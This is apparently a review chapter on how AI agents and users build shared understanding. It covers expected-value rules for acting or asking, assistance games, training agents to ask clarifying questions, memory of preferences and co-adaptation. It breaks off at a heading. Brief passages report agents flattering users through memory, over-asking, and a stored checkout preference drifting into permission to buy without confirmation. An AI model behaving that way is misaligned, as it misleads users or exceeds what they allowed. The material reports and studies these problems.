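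In sessions where the Guide could see the drawing, Claude 4.6 Sonnet predicted the Followers' labels correctly 75% of the time for the team's goal, 76% for the partner's understanding and 56% for the Follower's own reasons. For Guides, the figures were 48%, 51% and 27%. Even the 76% is weak, because a single label, "understood and aligned", covered about 71% of the actions in an average test session of this kind. Chen and colleagues suggest that Guides are harder to read because they plan the route and keep track of their partner without saying much about either. A user who instructs an agent is in much the same position as the Guide.

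### Acting, asking or waiting

When an agent is unsure what the user wants, Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Suppose acting scores 1 if the agent's guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. Asking scores 0.7, because the agent will then do the right thing but the user has to stop and answer. If the agent thinks its guess is right with probability *p*, the expected value of acting is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. This is more than 0.7 only when *p* is above 85%, so the agent should otherwise ask.

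If a second user has a call in five minutes and finds interruptions disruptive, asking might score only 0.2. The threshold for going ahead without asking then falls to 60%. If the agent's guess is 75% likely to be right, it should ask the first user and go ahead for the second.

The value of 0.7 for asking assumes that the answer tells the agent what the user wants. If the agent still gets it wrong one time in ten after asking, perhaps because the question was unclear, asking is worth only 0.5 and the threshold drops to 75%. The threshold also depends on how bad a mistake is. If a wrong action scores −2 because the agent has deleted something the user can't recover, the agent needs to be 90% sure before it acts without asking. If the user can easily undo the action and a mistake scores only −0.2, 75% is enough.

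When the user hasn't requested anything, the agent can also wait. LookOut had this option whenever the user opened an email. Suppose waiting scores 0, and asking scores 0.7 if the user wants help with the calendar but −0.2 if the question is a nuisance. The best choice depends on the probability that the user wants help, as follows.

| Probability that the user wants help | Wait | Ask | Act | Best choice |
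|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.11 | −0.80 | Wait |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | Ask |
| 90% | 0 | 0.61 | 0.80 | Act |

With these scores, LookOut should wait below about 22%, ask between 22% and 73%, and act above that. The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action bothers people more when they are concentrating on something else, which is a reason to require more certainty before acting. Users could also set LookOut's thresholds themselves.

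LookOut limited the damage from a wrong guess in two other ways. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. It also delayed its offers, because Horvitz had found that people need more time with longer messages before they are ready to deal with the calendar.

The rule depends on the agent's probabilities being accurate. An agent that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will act and score 0.2 on average, when asking would have scored 0.7.

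### Assistance games

Horvitz's rule requires someone to supply the value of asking the user a question. An assistance game is a mathematical model in which the agent can calculate that value itself. Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues at Berkeley introduced assistance games in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

The game has two players, the user and the agent, who both receive the same reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *b*; *θ*). Here *s* is the current state of the work, *a* is the user's action, *b* is the agent's action and *θ* is the user's goal. Only the user knows *θ*. The agent starts with a probability for each possible goal and revises these probabilities as it watches the user's actions.

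In the sales-report example, suppose the agent considers two goals equally likely: the user wants either a one-page summary for executives or the same report without its repetitions. The user then deletes the regional table by hand. If 80% of users who want a summary would do this, but only 20% of those who want to cut repetition, the probability of the summary rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

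This is still below the 85% threshold, so the agent should ask the patient user. If the user then deletes the footnotes, and the same percentages apply independently, the probability rises to 94% and the agent can act without asking.

In this model, asking a question is another way for the agent to get evidence about what the user wants. A question is worth asking when the answer is likely to change what the agent does and the improvement is worth more than the user's time. The agent also has a reason to accept corrections, because a user who undoes a change reveals something about the goal. The user has a reason to teach, and might carefully shorten the first section of a document by hand to show the agent what they want for the rest.

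The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on an accurate model of the user. The agent can draw the right conclusion from the deleted table only if the 80% and 20% are roughly correct, and a user who deleted it by accident will mislead the agent. Exact calculation is also impractical for most real tasks because the agent would have to consider every possible goal and every way the session could continue. Researchers who train language-model agents usually keep the hidden goal but train the agent on many simulated conversations instead of having it do the calculation.

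### Losing track when a request arrives in pieces

Language models need practice at finding out what the user wants because they tend to commit to a guess too early. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one maths problem, for example, the first message asked only when a boy would be ready for a snowball fight. Later messages gave the number of snowballs he makes per hour, the number he wants and the number that melt. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

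Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the models received an instruction in parts over a conversation than when they received it all at once. Performance fell even in conversations of only two turns. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed complete solutions too soon and then relied on those solutions even when later messages contradicted them.

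By running each conversation many times, Laban and colleagues could separate a model's aptitude (how well it does in its best runs) from its unreliability (the gap between its best and worst runs). According to *SeDT* (2026), which summarises their results, aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their success depended much more on how a particular conversation went.

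Newer models still have this problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models tested did worse when the request arrived in pieces, and the models that did best on complete requests didn't always lose the least. Letting a model look up documents doesn't solve the problem either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the highest-scoring model, 5.6 Luna, lost an average of 5.4 points over several turns, and the loss was significant in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and dataset.

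Those tests all used artificial conversations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real threads of patients' medical questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. This evidence is closer to real use but harder to interpret, because a patient's second question may be more difficult. Splitting up a fixed instruction avoids that problem.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) removed most of the loss by training models to hold back while information was missing and then answer as they would have answered the complete request. The models had no better answers to learn from than their own, so they apparently already had the ability and mainly needed to learn to wait. But waiting is always safe in these tests because the missing information is certain to arrive. A real user may never mention it unless the agent asks.

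### Training agents to ask

Developers commonly train models by rewarding each reply for how good it looks on its own. This discourages questions, since asking one doesn't immediately solve anything. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores a reply by what happens next. After each possible reply, a user simulator, which is a language model playing a user with a hidden goal, continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of these continuations. The score combines task success with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text the user had to read and write.

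In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote code that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model first asked which tool and settings to use. A judge who looked only at the immediate reply preferred the code because it seemed more complete. When Wu and colleagues looked two turns ahead, the question scored much higher because it led to a correct program.

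"CollabLLM: From Passive Responders to Active Collaborators" trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on writing, coding and mathematics with simulated users. Its task scores were on average 18.5% higher than those of the best untrained version, which was told to ask questions. These gains are relative and start from a low base. In one version of the training, for example, the share of working programs rose from 11.0% to 13.0%. In a later study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the models. Those who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original, and took 10.4% less time.

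The training also made the model ask when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but it answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Some participants in the writing study complained that the model asked for information they had already given.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, tried to prevent this by penalizing bad questions. Their agent either searches a software project for the functions that need changing to fix a bug, or researches answers to difficult questions. A language model first rewrites each precise request as a vague one. A simulated user keeps the precise version and uses it to answer the agent's questions. Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences, such as being asked no questions or getting replies in a particular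 data format. Sun and colleagues used 12 of these preferences in training and kept 8 for testing.

The reward is the sum of three terms:

- The task term measures whether the agent found the right functions or the right answer.
- The question term adds 0.05 if the user could answer every question easily from the precise request. It subtracts 0.1 for each question that the user thinks about but can't answer, and 0.5 for each one that would send the user off to do extra work, such as reading the code.
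- The preference term adds 0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's preference and subtracts points for violations.

These penalties work like the cost of asking in Horvitz's rule. Roughly speaking, a question that sends the user off to read code is worth asking only if it raises the task score by at least half a point, where a perfect result scores 1. The penalties are the same for everyone, so the agent can learn that a particular user dislikes interruptions only through the preference term.

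The results on finding functions show why the extra terms matter. The table gives the task score, the percentage of sessions that demanded little effort from the user, and the percentage in which the agent followed the user's preference, counting only sessions where it asked something.

| Agent | Task score | Low effort for the user | Preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6% | 13.0% |
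| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B trained on the task term only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B trained on all three terms | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training on the task alone raised the task score but made the agent worse at following preferences. With all three terms, the agent did almost as well on the task and much better with its users. It learned to ask at least one question in every session with a vague request, up from half, while still asking little when the request was precise. When Sun and colleagues removed the question term, the agent asked more and more questions that users couldn't answer easily.

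### What simulated users leave out

Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with the agents on 100 real software bugs. The participants gave the trained agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent resolved 71% of the bugs, compared with 70% before training and 85% for GPT-5, so users rated it well mainly because of how it interacted with them. They thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, but it asked more questions that took real effort to answer than the other agents did. The penalties had discouraged such questions in simulation, where the simulator estimated how much effort an answer would take.

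Whether training helps at all can depend on the choice of simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to act like a user. Another was trained on real users' messages from a large collection of conversations.

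Training with the role-playing simulator raised the model's score in simulated conversations from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared models side by side on writing tasks, they preferred the resulting model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the model trained with the realistic simulator 58.1% of the time. A larger role-playing simulator didn't help, perhaps because it wrote more fluently without behaving more like a person.

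Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to real users rephrasing things confusingly, skipping steps and getting frustrated, while a model playing the user is cooperative and well organised. An agent that has practised only with such a model does worse as a conversation with a less organised user goes on.

This result seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which also used a role-playing simulator and pleased real people. The two studies used similar writing tasks but differed in the model, the reward and the way people rated the results, so it is unclear which difference matters. Together they suggest that role-playing simulators sometimes work, but that higher simulated scores are poor evidence of improvement with real users.

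Imitating users more accurately would still leave out those who work out what they want during the task, because all these simulators receive a goal before the conversation starts and keep it to the end. An agent can learn from them how to uncover a goal, but it can't practise with a user who reads the first draft and realises that the report should be about something else. Even the people in Sun and colleagues' study stood in for users with a hidden but settled goal, since they could see the full description of the bug and the correct fix.

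### Showing what the agent has understood

Once the agent has guessed what the user wants, it can tell the user its guess before acting on it. Even a user who has stated a requirement clearly may not know whether the agent understood it. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has to fix a bug without breaking older versions of a program. The agent might miss that condition, plan the right fix but forget to update the tests, or write a fix so convoluted that nobody can review it quickly. The paper concludes that users need an easy way to check the agent's understanding as well as its results.

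The agent with the sales report could write, "I'm taking this as a one-page summary for executives, so I'll drop the regional table," and carry on unless the user objects. This can be better than both acting silently and asking. Suppose the guess is 80% likely to be right, and reading the message takes 0.1 off the score, so a right guess scores 0.9. If the guess is wrong, the user notices in time in eight cases out of ten. Those cases score 0.7, as before, and the other two score −1, for an average of 0.36. The expected score for sending the message is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.36 ≈ 0.79, compared with 0.7 for asking and 0.6 for acting silently. If the user never reads such messages, the agent might as well act silently.

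Language models don't do enough by themselves to find out what the user wants. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison in which models produced fewer of the clarifications and acknowledgements that people use to build common ground, and seemed to presume that it already existed. Teams that work with language models therefore often ask for these signals. For *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners, who described getting the system to restate its assumptions, summarise the state of the task or point out what it was unsure of. The practitioners also narrowed tasks and split them into stages, so that there was less to misunderstand.

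### Who repairs misunderstandings

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish three ways of working with an agent by who has to find and correct misunderstandings. In one-shot assistance, an agent asked to shorten a report returns a shorter version, which the user then fixes. In weak collaboration, the user sends the report back several times but has to work out alone what the agent misunderstood and how to explain the request better. In grounded collaboration, the agent helps find the problem, for example by pointing out that it dropped the regional table because it assumed the readers were executives.

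The number of messages a person and an agent exchange is a poor guide to how they share the work of repair, so weak collaboration, which involves a lot of back and forth, is easy to mistake for a partnership. The categories come from a small set of interviews, and Vishwarupe and colleagues didn't measure how common each one is.

In a large study, Shao and colleagues counted anything that slowed a user's progress as friction, from a vague request to a false answer, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. The user and the model both contributed in 42.0% of those conversations, typically when the user left something out and the model misread the request. The model alone was the source in 38.6%, and the user alone in 19.4%. Clearer requests would therefore help, but would not get rid of most friction.

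Users took active steps to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. The friction led to clarification, progress or learning in 81.5% of cases when users challenged the model's reasoning, and in 76.8% when they corrected a factual error. Rewording the same request was less successful, and was clearly unproductive about a fifth of the time. A likely reason is that a correction specifies what was wrong, which a reworded request does not. It is also possible that users who can spot faulty reasoning know more about the subject and would have done better anyway.

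Debugging software and developing a brand both involved a lot of friction, much of it productive. An agent that avoided all friction would have to stop asking questions and pointing out problems.

A language model labelled the conversations behind these figures, and at first its labels matched the researchers' only 56% of the time. The researchers improved its instructions until all the labels matched, but only on samples of ten conversations for each characteristic, so its error rate on the rest is unknown. The data also exclude Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code. An agent that runs alone for an hour can do a lot based on a wrong assumption before anyone notices, so repairs may be rarer with these products but take more effort.

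### Why shared files are not enough

The user and the agent may still need much of this repair even if the agent can read everything the user has written down. Lindley and colleagues studied two teams at work, as well as their own use of a shared store of files, and found that people and agents could have the same documents but understand them differently. They use the term "coordination continuity" for how well the partners keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes.

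One of the teams, a group of scientists, kept its notes, data definitions and specifications in a store that agents could read. Before an analysis, the agent asked the team structured questions one at a time. Once, three members gave different answers to the same question, revealing a disagreement that was not visible in the shared files. The team resolved such differences through discussion but did not record much of that discussion in the files. A colleague or agent that later took over the analysis could see what the team had decided but not why.

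In the other team, which did machine-learning research, members often believed they were pursuing the same objective but understood its priorities differently. They corrected this at regular meetings, but their interpretations diverged again between meetings. Agents made the problem worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

Lindley and colleagues' own store held goals, specifications and transcripts of 186 meetings. Agents looked at the written goals first, but these often weren't updated when the team's thinking changed in meetings and conversations. In the sales-report example, the file might still describe the report as a monthly record for the finance department, although the user decided last week that it should explain a fall in sales to the board. An agent that follows the file will work towards the outdated goal.

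Lindley and colleagues suggest that a team has to store a goal and also keep track of whether the goal is still current and who accepts it. They haven't yet tested this proposal, and their three cases were all groups of researchers, including themselves. But it fits a result they cite from Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who found that giving agents files of background information made them more expensive to run without generally making them more successful.

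## Learning from one session to the next

During a session, an agent may learn that a user's monthly sales report is for the board and that the user dislikes pie charts. Unless these facts carry over to later sessions, the agent has to learn them again next month. Developers can store them in written notes or train them into the model's weights.

### Notes and skills

Stored notes usually contain memory and skills. Memory covers facts and preferences, such as "the board meets on the second Thursday" or "the user prefers tables". A skill is a procedure the agent can reuse, such as collecting the sales figures and checking them against the accounts before writing the summary.

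A note can fail to help at several points. A language model first has to read the record of a session and write down what is worth keeping. When a new request arrives, the software either inserts all the notes or searches for those that seem relevant. Then the agent has to act on what it reads. *Leto* (2026) measured the last two steps separately, using a test of whether agents follow a preference that the user stated earlier. The paper's proposed memory system got the preference into the context 84% of the time, compared with 12–69% for the other systems tested. When the preference was in the context, the agent followed it 64% of the time with the proposed system and 32–56% with the others. With the full history, the preference was always in the context, but the agent followed it only 3.3% of the time.

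Preferences about how the agent should help, such as whether it should ask before acting, are harder to learn because people seldom state them. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents over 99 sessions with each of four simulated users, who were modelled on television comedy characters and showed their preferences only by how they reacted to the agent. Agents with memory systems that searched for relevant notes did no better than agents with no memory. Even when the right preference was available to them, the agents tended to revert to their default behaviour.

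### Learning from what users change

Users reveal a lot about their preferences when they edit a draft. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) proposed PRELUDE, a framework in which an agent tries to learn the preferences behind a user's edits and applies them to later drafts. CIPHER, an algorithm that implements it, outperformed the alternatives on two tasks. But GPT-4 simulated the user, and the paper left testing with people and training the model's weights to future work.

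Wang and colleagues studied 30 people working with AI agents on 600 tasks. Half the people worked on abstracts for award-winning papers, and the other half, who had experience in data analysis, made charts. In each half, five people worked with an agent that learned by keeping notes, five with one that learned by updating its weights, and five with one that didn't learn.

Besides sending messages, participants could edit a draft directly, change the agent's plan, add or correct grading criteria, and overrule the automatic grades. People making charts could drag a label to a new position, and the software changed the code to match.

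After each task, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, updated the memory and skills of the agents that learned through notes. A typical entry was "the figure title should be bold-typed". The model's instructions were to keep lasting preferences, merge duplicates and leave out details that were unlikely to matter again, such as the colour of one bar. Participants could read and edit the result.

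For the other agents, Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one output to another. They used the agent's first draft as the worse output and the session's final draft as the better one. The researchers condensed the many edits behind the final draft into a single attempt, so that the model would learn to produce such a draft without help. They also had the model write new drafts during training and used these as further examples of the worse output.

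Let π be the probability that the model now gives to a draft, and π₀ the probability that it gave before training on that session. Training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(final)/π₀(final)) − log(π(first)/π₀(first))]).

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the final draft and halves the probability of the first draft. With β = 1, the bracket becomes log 4, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

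This calculation doesn't explain why the user preferred the final draft. The model can therefore pick up habits the user couldn't have put into words, but also differences the user didn't care about.

The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra numbers used alongside the model's original weights, so a developer can keep a separate adapter for each user without copying the whole model. Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent directly for its rubric scores, but its drafts kept scoring around 0.3–0.4 out of 1. The agent rarely produced a good draft by chance, so it had few to learn from.

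### How much the agents improved

To measure learning, Wang and colleagues graded the agent's first draft on each task, written before any feedback on that task, against the rubric as it stood when the user had finished. For comparison, an agent that had learned nothing did the same tasks. The final draft, written after the user's help, gave a rough upper limit. The table shows the average percentage of criteria that the drafts met.

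| Task and method | First draft without learning | First draft with learning | Final draft with the user's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, notes | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Abstracts, weights | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
| Charts, notes | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 |
| Charts, weights | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 |

In each row, learning closed about half the gap between the unaided first draft and the final one. The paper's text gives the relative gain in the last row as 20.9%, but these scores imply 17.5%.

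The agents also did better on 30 new tasks without further help from the user. With notes, scores rose from 90.2 to 93.5 for abstracts and from 89.9 to 92.1 for charts. With training, they rose from 88.0 to 93.0 for abstracts and from 86.2 to 91.2 for charts.

These results are good evidence that an agent can learn something useful from 20 tasks, but they don't show which method is better. A different group of people tested each method, and the unadapted agent scored 77.0 on charts with one group and 69.0 with the other. Every gain was statistically significant, but the tests treated each group's 100 tasks as independent even though they came from only five people.

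The rubrics are another reason for doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the agent's notes, updated the rubrics during the sessions, and wrote the rubrics for the 30 new tasks, using the users' own guidelines and a summary of their earlier criteria. If it tended to notice certain things about a user, those things could end up in both the notes and the criteria for grading the agent's work. This can't explain all of the improvement, because the agents that learned through their weights improved at least as much without the notes. Having users compare drafts without knowing which agent wrote them would be a better check.

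The methods also differ in how much text the agents read and write. The agents with trained weights had 62.6% less text to read for abstracts and 88.3% less for charts. The agents with notes wrote messages to users that were more than twice as long as the unadapted agent's.

Most of what the agents learned came from actions other than messages. Wang and colleagues tested how much notes from sessions in which the agent hadn't learned would have helped it. Notes made from messages alone raised scores from 80.8 to 81.9 for abstracts and from 66.4 to 68.0 for charts. Notes that drew on everything the users had done raised them to 84.9 and 75.6, probably because moving a label is easier than describing where it should go.

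The agents learned some lessons much more easily than others. In the abstracts, they picked up 70–74% of users' preferences about terminology and surface form, but only 42–43% of those about how to frame the problem and how specific to be. In the charts, they met 94.4% of the requirements for the web page's code but missed 50–60% of those for colour and emphasis. The best way to frame a problem depends on the paper, unlike a rule such as a ban on dashes, which applies to every abstract. Twenty examples may be too few to teach this judgement.

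On average, about 70% of a user's criteria were shared. A criterion counted as shared if more than 60% of the other users' rubrics for the same task also covered it. With this much overlap, a developer might combine what several agents had learned and give it to everyone. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways. Merging the agents' notes improved charts by 1.1% but made abstracts 2.7% worse. Averaging their adapters improved charts by 3.1% and abstracts by 1.0%.

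### Memory in current assistants

Commercial assistants rely heavily on notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. An older version of the feature keeps a list of separate entries, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary.

In June 2026, OpenAI listed three aims for this memory: to carry useful information forward, to follow preferences and to stay current. For example, a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday is out of date by that Sunday. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's scores, in which recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, following preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Despite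 this large improvement, ChatGPT still failed to follow a preference more than a quarter of the time in OpenAI's own tests.

Users make few of the decisions about what to store. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts and found that only 84 of them (4%) came from an explicit request, with a word such as "remember" or "save". The search could have missed requests in other words, but ChatGPT had evidently saved most entries without being asked, which meant predicting whether each remark would still matter later.

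Companies also train their models on live use. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off. The developers of the programming tool Cursor Tab retrain it on users' reactions every couple of hours. Both companies train for users in general, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each person.

### When an exception becomes a rule

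The most typical error of an agent that learns is turning a one-off exception into a standing rule. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on how people and agents adjust to each other, gives the example of a user booking a work trip while the company's payment account is unavailable. The user writes, "Use my personal card this time; I will request reimbursement." On the next trip, the agent suggests the personal card again, and the user accepts because it is convenient. After a few trips, this has become routine, and the user is paying for every flight up front and claiming the money back from the employer later.

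In a less obvious example, a user says that a less convenient airport is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent stores this as a general rule and applies it to a later trip, when a short journey to the airport matters more to the user than the money. The user had not indicated whether the preference was for one trip or all of them.

This error is older than language models. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013), the Nest study that Cila reports, is based on interviews with 23 people in 19 households that had the thermostat. When one man's pregnant daughter was visiting, he turned the temperature down because she disliked the heat, and the Nest began to do the same every day. It could detect the change but not the reason for it. People with regular routines were more often satisfied, since they gave the thermostat fewer exceptions to learn.

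A language model can recognize that a preference is temporary when the user says "this time", but users often leave that out. *PERMA* (2026) points out that many indirect signals in a conversation reflect the situation at that moment rather than a lasting trait. Even when the conversation makes the limits of a preference clear, a model can lose them when it condenses the conversation into a note.

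Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this in *MemBubble*. They took preferences from real conversations and asked open questions on a related subject in a different situation. In one conversation, a user had asked for help with a tribute to the jazz musician Pat Metheny. The later request was to name a musician to represent a country at a diplomatic event. When GPT-5.6 Luna had the full history in its context, it named four different musicians across ten answers. It named Metheny all ten times with four of the five memory systems, and nine times with the fifth.

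Across 1,000 such cases and six models, the memory systems reduced the variety of answers by an average of 34.7% compared with the full history. The variety measure was entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more options. Because the full history contained the same preference, the loss must come from how the systems selected and presented it. Telling the model to give novel answers and rewording the request did not close the gap. A separate problem is that memory can make an agent more flattering.

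Long and Chilton's user loses some convenience and the use of some money. The error is more dangerous when it affects what the agent may do without asking. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how a preference for fast checkout could gradually become permission to buy things without confirmation. The survey also criticises memory tests for treating more obedience to stored preferences as always better, since an agent should sometimes ignore a preference that no longer applies.

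Newer tests have begun to measure this. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. Li and colleagues gave their simulated users some preferences that differed between work and private life, such as how much the agent may do by itself. An agent that stored its memory in files chose the right preference more often than one without memory, but it also applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong.

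Agents can overgeneralise about tasks as well as about people. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) includes a note from simulated science experiments that a lighter or other source of fire may be necessary to change the state of water outdoors. Fire may help to boil water but not to freeze it.

### Why repetition can mislead

One protection is to wait until a preference appears more than once. A set of instructions in *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026) tells the model to store a preference only if it appears in at least two conversations. This would keep out many exceptions, but not those the agent has encouraged the user to repeat.

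Suppose that after the first trip, the agent puts the chance that the user has switched to the personal card for good at 10%. On the second trip, the agent leaves the choice open. Users who have switched pick the personal card 95% of the time, and users who haven't switched pick it 10% of the time. If this user picks it, the probability of a lasting switch rises to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 51%.

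Now suppose that the agent has already filled in the personal card, and that 60% of users who haven't switched let it pass because changing it is a nuisance. The same payment then raises the probability only to

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 15%.

An agent that only counts payments will treat these cases alike. To learn correctly, it has to record whether the user chose the card or just accepted the agent's suggestion. Training on final drafts has the same problem, because a user may leave something in the draft without liking it.

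### Marking exceptions and asking about them

Yang and Newman suggest exception flagging, in which the system learns from ordinary behaviour but lets users mark actions it should ignore. The thermostat could have a "just today" button, for example. They think this would be simple to build but hard to design well, because people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception. People may find it easier to recognise one afterwards, but it isn't clear when the system should ask them to look back.

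ChatGPT's temporary chats do something similar for a whole conversation, since they neither create nor update memories. A user could handle the payment problem in a temporary chat without saving the personal card to memory. But if the user also mentioned a new passport number or a lasting dislike of early flights, the agent wouldn't save that either.

An agent can also ask the user. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) distinguishes a standing rule, which applies to a recurring decision in future tasks, from a detail of the current task. Its agents may ask users about standing rules, but every question uses up some of the user's patience. Horvitz's method of weighing benefits against drawbacks applies here, but the benefit of an answer now extends over many sessions.

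If there is a 20% chance that the agent has the wrong rule about cards, and the user loses 0.3 each time the card is wrong, the expected loss is 0.06 per trip. If asking about the rule means a loss of 0.2, it isn't worthwhile for one trip but is for four or more, provided that the user wouldn't otherwise notice and correct the mistake.

Long and Chilton propose that the agent should ask about an exception once the reason for it has gone, for example, "The company account is available again. Switch back?" To do this, the agent needs to have stored the reason, in a note such as "personal card while the company account is down" rather than "prefers personal card". The agent can also tell the user that it has applied a preference only to the current booking and has not saved it.

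### Inspection, expiry and deletion

Users can correct a wrong note only if they can find it. ChatGPT offers a summary of what it remembers, which users can correct, and sometimes lists the chats, files or memories that contributed to an answer. But OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can omit details and that the list may be incomplete.

*FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika, suggests that the lists of stored memories users can open are incomplete. Specific questions about personal details revealed on average 21.2% more stored information than the lists did. In one test, Gemini and Copilot displayed no stored memories. A user who finds nothing about payment cards in the list therefore can't be sure that the agent has no rule about them.

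Expiry removes notes that nobody looks at. A note about the birthday party can have an end date, but many preferences lapse because of an event rather than on a set date. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models can infer a new preference from something in a user's life before the user states it. In Li and colleagues' study, each simulated user changed one preference after each of five events, and the memory systems had trouble tracking the changes. Deleting every note after a few months would remove outdated preferences, but the user would have to teach the agent the lasting ones again.

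The same information can be stored in several places, so deleting it can take several steps. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. To remove the information, the user has to delete both, along with any copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Deletion can have side effects too. A Nest owner in Yang and Newman's study deleted all the temporary changes his thermostat had memorised, and the thermostat then stopped learning his settings. He never found out why and suspected it was his fault.

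Rollback, or restoring an earlier version, is useful when a bad change has affected several notes. ChatGPT has a version history for saved memories on some plans. With written notes, a user can also restore or remove a single line. A developer who saves a copy of a user's adapter after each session can restore the copy from before the mistake, but this discards everything the agent has learned since.

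## What happens when the agent and the user both adapt

Users learn from working with an agent, but an agent that learns from notes or training treats their preferences as settled and tries to work them out gradually. Suppose the agent handled long requests badly in the first month, so the user began asking for the sales report one paragraph at a time. The agent stores a note that this user likes to work in small pieces, then stops after every paragraph. The user takes this as proof that the agent can't manage more. Each has adapted sensibly to the other, but the report now takes longer than it needs to.

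*Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2025) traces research on co-adaptation across shared robot control, brain–computer interfaces, manufacturing and assistive devices. Robots and video games suit experiments on co-adaptation because an observer can see exactly when one partner gives way to the other.

### Why two learners are harder than one

An agent can keep getting better at predicting a person who never changes, but if the person is also learning, the agent's evidence goes out of date, partly because of the agent's own behaviour. In the assistance-game example, 80% of users who wanted a one-page summary deleted the regional table by hand. Once these users discover that the agent will write a summary on request, few will bother to delete anything, and the 80% figure will no longer be accurate. The user's knowledge of the agent also goes out of date,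 because it describes how the agent behaved before it learned about them.

The partners may also both give way at once, like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side, so two very accommodating partners can take longer to agree than a pair with settled roles. Suppose there are two ways of doing a task and each partner starts with a different one. At each step, the user switches with probability *p* and the agent with probability *q*. They agree only if exactly one of them switches, which has probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). If both switch 90% of the time, this probability is only 18%, and they need between five and six steps on average to agree. If both switch half the time, it is 50%. If one always switches and the other never does, they agree at the next step.

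Finally, the user and agent may settle on a poor convention, where a convention is one of several workable ways of doing a task together. Suppose the user pastes sales figures into the chat every month, although the agent could read them from the company's database. Each step of work scores 1 if both use the database, 0.6 if both rely on pasting, and 0 if they do different things. Once both are used to pasting, the score drops from 0.6 to 0 if only one of them switches. The habit can therefore last for years, even though both would gain by switching together.

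### A model of who gives way

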